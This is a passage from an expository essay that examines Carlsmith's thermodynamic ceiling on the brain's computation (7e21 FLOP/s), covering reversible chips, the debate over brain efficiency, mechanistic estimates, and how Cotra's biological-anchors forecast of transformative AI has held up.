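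Since Carlsmith wrote, the London company Vaire Computing has built a test chip, Ice River, that recovers part of the energy from each operation and uses it in the next. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that the power supply doing this is on the chip itself. The savings are modest so far. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, where 1.0 would mean no net gain. A factor of 1.41 corresponds to a saving of about 30%, the figure in TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'*.

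Hannah Earley of Vaire said that the company had put most of its effort into the energy-recycling circuit and had kept the logic simple (eeNews Europe, *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit*). A second chip is meant to focus on logic. FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, and that reversible chips could in theory be up to 4,000 times more efficient than ordinary ones. If a chip like the B200 achieved the full gain, each FLOP would still use about 40,000 times 0.69 kT.

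Some memory devices come much closer to the limit. *"Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics"* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting bit that flips for an estimated five times the minimum energy. But it operates at −269 °C, where the minimum is over 70 times lower than at room temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator would need about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from that temperature to a warm room, which cancels the energy saved by running the device cold. The device is also a single memory bit rather than a computer, and the brain works at 37 °C.

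### Efficient biology

Some biological machinery is far more efficient than a neuron. One example is translation, in which a cell reads a genetic message and assembles the matching protein. In *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*, Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017) found that translation uses only about ten times the Landauer bound in energy per amino acid. In the conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Wolpert put it at around a hundred times the bound.

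A rough calculation gives a figure between the two. Choosing one of 20 amino acids specifies up to 4.3 bits, for which Landauer's minimum is 3 kT. The cell uses the equivalent of about four ATP molecules, or 100 kT, to add each amino acid, which is about 33 times the minimum.

Translation is consistent with premise (1*), since it still uses more than 0.69 kT per bit. If the whole brain used ten times the minimum energy per bit, and each bit corresponded to one FLOP, the limit would be 7e20 FLOP/s. But translation shows that warm, wet molecular machinery need not waste millions of kT. Wolpert expects neurons to be much less efficient than translation, though he says he doesn't know.

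Frank was the most open to the possibility that the brain uses nearly reversible processes. He had near-equilibrium chemical reactions in mind, and Open Philanthropy's notes list several other candidates. The slow changes involved in learning might dissipate less energy per update than a spike does. Subtle chemical effects might alter the correlations between brain regions, or add helpful noise. Frank knew of no evidence for such processes and none that ruled them out. He leaned weakly towards thinking that a digital model of cognition could omit them, but he isn't a neuroscientist and wasn't confident about this.

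The brain's energy budget can't show whether the brain does hidden reversible computing, because a process that dissipates almost nothing would hardly appear in it, however much it computed. Lennie's accounting shows that spikes use a lot of energy, but not that they do all the computing. The case against hidden reversible computing has to rest on what such computing would require.

Kaplan gave several reasons to doubt that the brain could meet those requirements, and Open Philanthropy published them in its notes of their conversation:

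- Brain tissue is noisy. If a cell makes its signal larger to overcome noise, it can't be operating reversibly, because the noise produces waste heat. Kaplan thought essentially all the brain's processes worked this way.
- Signals in the brain depend on diffusion, and diffusion increases entropy.
- Each neuron would need a specialised component in a carefully controlled environment, and it would be hard to keep this running for long. Quantum computers, which are a kind of reversible computer, face the same difficulty even in a laboratory.

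He also had an evolutionary reason to doubt that neurons contain much hidden computation of any kind. Neurons don't differ much between species, and he found it implausible that animals with very few neurons do vast amounts of computing inside each one. Anyone who thinks human neurons do this needs to explain when the ability evolved.

The point about diffusion seems stronger than the general worry about warmth. Dago and Bellon's cantilever flipped a bit for less than 0.69 kT because its own momentum could carry it across. Frank notes that engineers can also use inertia to send signals with very little loss, but the brain can't because it relies on diffusion. Translation also takes place in warm water, but inside one molecular machine, and it doesn't have to carry a signal along centimetres of axon.

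### The dispute over brain efficiency

A later argument about AI concerned the same quantities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, had said that the brain was about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Jacob Cannell replied in a series of blog posts that the brain was close to the limit. The pseudonymous DaemonicSigil disputed Cannell's physics in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disagreeing with him about the energy needed for reliable bits, multiplication and wires.

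Cannell argued that Landauer's minimum, 0.69 kT, is too little energy for a reliable bit. Thermal noise can push a bit over an energy barrier of height E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT). A barrier of 1 electronvolt, about 37 kT at body temperature, reduces this probability to about 1 in 1e16. If the device loses all of that energy whenever it erases the bit, each erasure uses about 50 times Landauer's minimum. DaemonicSigil replied that a device can recover most of the barrier energy, so physics requires it to dissipate only Landauer's minimum, even for a very reliable bit. Cannell agreed that this was possible in principle, but said that conventional computers and brains lose all of the energy.

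Cannell assumed that synapses multiply using analogue signals carried by many charged particles. Random variation grows with the square root of the number of particles, so each extra bit of precision requires four times as many. An 8-bit multiplication takes about 65,000 particles at 0.1 electronvolts each, or roughly 6,000 electronvolts. DaemonicSigil objected that nothing in physics requires analogue multiplication. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers has to erase at most 16 bits, so the minimum energy is less than 0.32 electronvolts.

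Cannell also argued that wires dissipate energy along their whole length, so even a perfect processor would use a lot of energy to move data. DaemonicSigil replied that moving a bit requires no minimum energy, because a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Light and superconductors can carry signals with little loss, though Cannell considered them impractical for the short, dense connections inside a chip or brain. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Steven Byrnes disputed Cannell's claim that losses in current chips are already about as low as they will ever be.

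The discussion continued under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. One commenter asked how a synapse could be near a thermodynamic limit when it releases about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and then has to pump them back. Cannell replied that a synapse does much more than pass on one bit, because it also stores a connection strength, multiplies the incoming signal by it and adjusts it during learning. He said a digital circuit that did all this would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more. Another commenter answered that the computation needed to simulate a process doesn't measure the useful computation it performs. Simulating the particles of a gas might take 1e15 FLOP/s, but that doesn't mean the gas is performing 1e15 FLOP/s.

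Cannell eventually said that he should describe his limits as limits on conventional, irreversible computers. With that qualification, much of the disagreement is about which machines anyone could build, and Carlsmith's ceiling of 7e21 holds on either side's figures. Twenty watts is enough for about 2e16 multiplications per second at 6,000 electronvolts each, or about 4e20 at 0.32 electronvolts each. Reversible machines could exceed the ceiling under DaemonicSigil's physics, but DaemonicSigil doesn't suggest that the brain is one. If the brain is as wasteful as DaemonicSigil thinks, it does less computing with its energy than the limit permits, which puts it further below the ceiling.

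### What remains of 0.69 kT

Carlsmith considers the hardware evidence fairly strong support for premise (1*), but he concedes that the argument now makes little use of Landauer's principle, because the premise goes straight from energy to FLOP/s without the step through erasures. He thinks matching the brain probably takes no more than one FLOP for each 0.69 kT the brain uses. Without erasures in the argument, however, he sees no clear reason to focus on 0.69 kT rather than some other amount.

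The choice makes a large difference, because the ceiling falls in proportion as the assumed minimum rises:

| Minimum energy for one FLOP's worth of work | Source of the figure | Ceiling at 20 watts (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 kT | Landauer's minimum for one erasure | 7e21 |
| 25 kT | One ATP | 2e20 |
| 250 kT | Christiano's minimum of 10 ATP | 2e19 |
| 1e5 kT | Lowest cost of sending a bit in the blowfly's retina | 5e16 |
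| 2e5 kT | Cannell's analogue multiplication | 2e16 |

The measurements of neurons fit the larger minimums better than they fit 0.69 kT. But using a larger minimum to set a ceiling means assuming more about how neurons compute, which the limit method was meant to avoid.

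## The other estimates and Cotra's forecast

Carlsmith's other methods mostly give estimates more than ten thousand times lower than the ceiling of 7e21 FLOP/s. The ceiling therefore matters mainly for a few high estimates that assume each neuron does a great deal of hidden computing.

### From synapses to FLOP/s

The mechanistic method adds up the FLOP/s needed for ordinary signalling between neurons, for learning, and for other signals such as those from non-neuronal cells. Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell affects a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

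The calculation starts with the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, based on about 100 billion neurons and 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. Each synapse receives about 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average. Many older estimates assumed rates nearer 100, which Carlsmith considers too high, mainly because Lennie's estimate of the brain's energy budget is too small to support that many spikes.

At the low end, each arriving spike takes one FLOP. The spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a computer can imitate this with one addition. Eight bits of precision are probably enough, since most estimates of what a synapse can store are below five bits. At the high end, each spike takes 100 FLOPs. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs for the way a synapse's conductance changes over about 20 milliseconds, and Carlsmith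 added a margin for anything Sarpeshkar had missed.

Low end: 1e14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 1e13 FLOP/s

High end: 1e15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOPs = 1e17 FLOP/s

A model of the brain must also work out when each neuron fires. This might seem negligible, because there are so many fewer neurons than synapses. But a synapse needs attention only when a spike arrives, while most neuron models recalculate the cell's state at every time step, often 1,000 or more times per second. The total depends heavily on the choice of model:

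| Model of a neuron | FLOPs per time step | Time step | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 ms | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking model | 13 | 1 ms | about 1e15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations, one compartment | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 1e17 |
| Deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 2e7 | 1 ms | about 2e21 |
| Detailed biophysical model of a cortical neuron | perhaps 1e10 | 1 ms | perhaps 1e24 |

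Carlsmith thinks that the Hodgkin–Huxley equations already include more detail than the brain's tasks require, so he uses 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for firing as well. If learning resembles gradient descent, the usual way of training artificial networks, it only roughly doubles the computation. His overall range remains 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

The estimate would be higher if the simulation updated every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived. That would require up to 1e18 updates per second. At 100 FLOPs each, the total would be up to 1e20 FLOP/s, still 70 times below the ceiling.

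### Scaling up from one part of the brain

The retina is a natural starting point for the functional method because researchers know roughly what it does and can measure the light that enters it and the spikes that leave it. Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with 1e9 calculations per second, and scaled this up to 1e14 for the whole brain. Ralph Merkle made a similar calculation and got 1e12 to 1e14. Deep neural networks that predict the firing of individual retinal cells need far more computation, and scaling that up to the whole brain gives as much as 1e20 FLOP/s.

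Other estimates compare the brain with artificial systems that do similar tasks. Eric Drexler used systems for image recognition, speech recognition and translation, and concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain. But the visual cortex may do much more than classify images, so comparing it with an image classifier may leave out most of its work. Carlsmith treats the estimates based on the visual cortex as weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't much too low. He gives even less weight to estimates based on neural networks that model the retina, partly because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain.

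For the communication method, the research group AI Impacts estimated how fast the brain moves information between neurons, then converted that rate to FLOP/s using the ratio of communication to arithmetic in a few computers. This gave 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s, an estimate Carlsmith had not vetted.

### The estimates near the ceiling

Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. The successful network had seven layers with 128 channels each and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. It performs about 10 million multiply-and-add steps for each simulated millisecond, or 2e10 FLOP/s. When the researchers removed the currents through NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. This suggests that these receptors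 make the neuron hard to predict.

Giving every neuron in the brain such a network would take 2e21 FLOP/s, which only just fits under the 7e21 ceiling. An equal share of the brain's 20 watts allows each neuron at most 7e10 erasures per second, or about three for every FLOP its network performs. The networks would exceed the stricter ceilings. They would need twice the brain's power if each FLOP took 8 erasures, and ten times its power if each FLOP used one ATP molecule.

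The network's size may reflect the difficulty of imitating a neuron more than the work the neuron does. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might do as well, and their network predicted individual spikes and voltages more precisely than the brain's tasks may require. They proposed testing whether a real neuron could learn a task that needs a network of this size, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that simple neuron models leave out a great deal. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

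Some estimates are clearly above the ceiling of 7e21 FLOP/s. The detailed biophysical model in the table would take about 1e24 FLOP/s for a whole brain, though that figure is very rough. At a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to lie between spiking neurons, at 1e18 FLOP/s, and the cell's metabolism, at 1e25. Henry Markram, who led a large brain-simulation project, put a molecular simulation at 4e29. If Carlsmith's premises hold, matching the brain doesn't require any of the models above the ceiling, however realistic they are. This is harder to show with the mechanistic method, which requires a separate argument for each omitted detail.

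### How independent the evidence is

Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He gives less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed, so the chance he gives to more than 7e21 must also be below 10%.

Carlsmith bases his confidence on more than Landauer's principle. He found some related arguments persuasive, several experts were quite sure of them, and his other methods gave lower numbers. For example, according to Open Philanthropy's notes, Riedel expected the brain to compute much less than the principle allows, because most of the entropy it produces comes from cell maintenance and other processes unrelated to computing.

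Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts but did not try to find a representative sample. He spoke to people who were willing to discuss the subject, some of them recommended by other interviewees. He thought this selection probably favoured people sympathetic to low estimates. Neuroscientists have no consensus on how detailed a model has to be. Several told him that opinions, including their own, may come partly from their training or from a wish for their research to matter.

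The methods also share evidence. The firing rates in the mechanistic estimate depend on Lennie's energy budget, which also supports the claim that a synapse uses millions of times 0.69 kT per spike. If spikes used a tenth as much energy, neurons could fire about ten times as often. The top of the mechanistic range would rise to 1e18 FLOP/s, and the energy available for each synaptic event would fall by a factor of ten. An error of that size would affect both results, though it would overturn neither.

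Some of the advice also overlaps. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested the one-FLOP model of a synapse and the argument that a neuron's branching structure limits the computation in its dendrites. Christiano advised on learning, neuron models and Landauer's principle. Earlier mechanistic estimates add little independent support, because nearly all of them multiply the number of synapses by firing rates and would share any error in that approach.

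The functional method is the most independent of the four because it is based on what a part of the brain accomplishes, not on how its cells do it. But its scaling from that part to the whole brain is the least certain. The ceiling cannot serve as a separate check on the low estimates, because those estimates are part of Carlsmith's reason for believing the ceiling.

### From the brain to a training run

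Carlsmith's colleague Cotra used his work to forecast transformative AI, AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford it. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, valued the approach for the limits it places on when transformative AI might arrive.

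Cotra's central estimate for the brain was about 1e15 FLOP/s. She raised it tenfold, to 1e16, because she judged existing AI designs to be less efficient than brains. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she based this adjustment on comparisons between human inventions and their natural counterparts, and between AI systems and animals with similar computing power, such as DeepMind's StarCraft player and a honeybee.

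Cotra next estimated the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a network learns. A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOPs per parameter for each input it processes. A model working at human speed might process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs per second. Cotra chose about 30 FLOP/s per parameter, which gives 3e14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain.

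Her formula for the training computation is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs in a subjective second, the time in which it processes as much information as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters. H is the "effective horizon", the number of subjective seconds it takes to find out whether a change to the model has helped. K and α determine how many horizons of experience a model of a given size needs. According to Epoch AI's summary, the median is about 1e32 FLOP for horizons up to 17 minutes, 3e34 for horizons up to 12 days, and 1e37 for horizons up to 32 years.

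The formula has no term for a physical limit, so the ceiling can affect the result only through F. Cotra derived F's distribution in Part 1 of her draft with the help of Carlsmith's analysis. It is unclear from Part 3, where the formula appears, whether she cut off that distribution at the ceiling or relied only on the low probability Carlsmith gave to very high figures.

The effect of a much higher F is easier to work out. Suppose the model needed 1e21 FLOP/s instead of 1e16, with the same ratio of FLOP/s to parameters. F and P would each rise by a factor of 1e5. Cotra treats α as uncertain, but her medians imply a value of about 0.7. Her "genome anchor", which assumes as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (about 7.5e8), has a median of 1e33 FLOP. The long-horizon network has 400,000 times as many parameters and needs about 10,000 times as much training, and 400,000^0.7 is roughly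 10,000. The increase is then

1e5 × (1e5)^0.7 ≈ 3e8

The medium-horizon estimate would increase from 3e34 to about 1e43 FLOP. With α at 0.8, it would increase by a factor of 1e9 instead. Either way, the training run would need more computation than the 1e41 FLOP Cotra estimated for all of animal evolution.

### Landauer's principle applied to evolution

Cotra reached 1e41 FLOP by assuming that about 1e21 animals were alive at any time over the billion years since neurons appeared. She assumed each performed 1e4 FLOP/s, as much as a nematode worm. She intended this figure as a soft upper limit on what human engineers would need. Ege Erdil, in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, checked it with Landauer's principle. The Earth absorbs and radiates a known amount of energy, which limits how many bits anything on its surface can erase.

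Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out Erdil's steps. The energy is about 4e24 joules per year. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of outer space, erasing a bit takes 3e-23 joules, which allows about 1e47 erasures per year. Erdil then reduced this figure for four reasons:

- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which costs a factor of 100.
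- Each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures.
- Real systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times Landauer's minimum.
- Only about a hundredth to a thousandth of the energy goes into evolution.

This leaves about 1e36 FLOP per year, or 1e45 over a billion years. Without the reductions, the total would be 1e56. The result therefore depends mostly on judgements about biology and hardware, as it does in Carlsmith's argument. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Landauer's minimum with the efficiency of a human brain or body and got 6e40 and 2e40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. But using the brain's efficiency requires an estimate of its FLOP/s, so their result is no longer a limit from physics.

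### How the forecast has fared

Cotra's model gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI. Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in 2026 and found that this date now looks about twenty years too late (Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*). Cotra had predicted spending on AI and the price of computation fairly well. Her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. She assumed about 30% per year, but the actual rate was about 200%.

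Her assumption came mostly from a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Later research found much faster progress on harder tasks. Because of this and smaller errors, she underestimated the growth of effective computation, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the methods. It grew 10.7-fold per year, not 3.6-fold. When John Crox updated the model with the newer figures in 2025, the predicted date moved to 2030.

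Astral Codex Ten doesn't blame the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. That isn't strong evidence that the estimate was right, because the forecast is not very sensitive to it. With α at 0.7, a tenfold error in F changes the training computation by a factor of 50, and at 10.7-fold annual growth developers make up that difference in less than two years. Raising F to 1e21 would add only about eight years, if growth could continue at that rate that long.

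### Current AI systems and the ceiling

Reaching the ceiling of 7e21 FLOP/s would take about 3 million Nvidia B200 chips, drawing around 3 gigawatts. Running one copy of a language model takes far less computation. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter it uses. GPT-3, released in 2020, had about 1e11 parameters. A model that used a hundred times as many for every token and produced 100 tokens per second would need about 2e15 FLOP/s. A thousand copies working together would need 2e18 FLOP/s, which is 3,500 times below the ceiling.

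On such budgets, AI systems already do some of what Carlsmith had in mind. One of his examples was to read a description of a complex software problem and write code that solves it within an hour. Alexander's 2026 review cites measurements by the evaluation group METR showing that AI systems had progressed from tasks that take people seconds to tasks that take them hours, and were close to tasks that take a full day (Astral Codex Ten). For the tasks they can do, AI systems are more direct evidence of how much computation is enough than any estimate from the brain, because engineers can count the computation these systems use.

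But their success doesn't confirm the premises behind the ceiling. A brain could do more than one FLOP's worth of work for each 0.69 kT it dissipates, and a machine could still reach the same answer with a method that takes less computation. When current systems fail at a task, the cause may be their training, their memory or the data they learned from, so the failure doesn't show that they need more FLOP/s.
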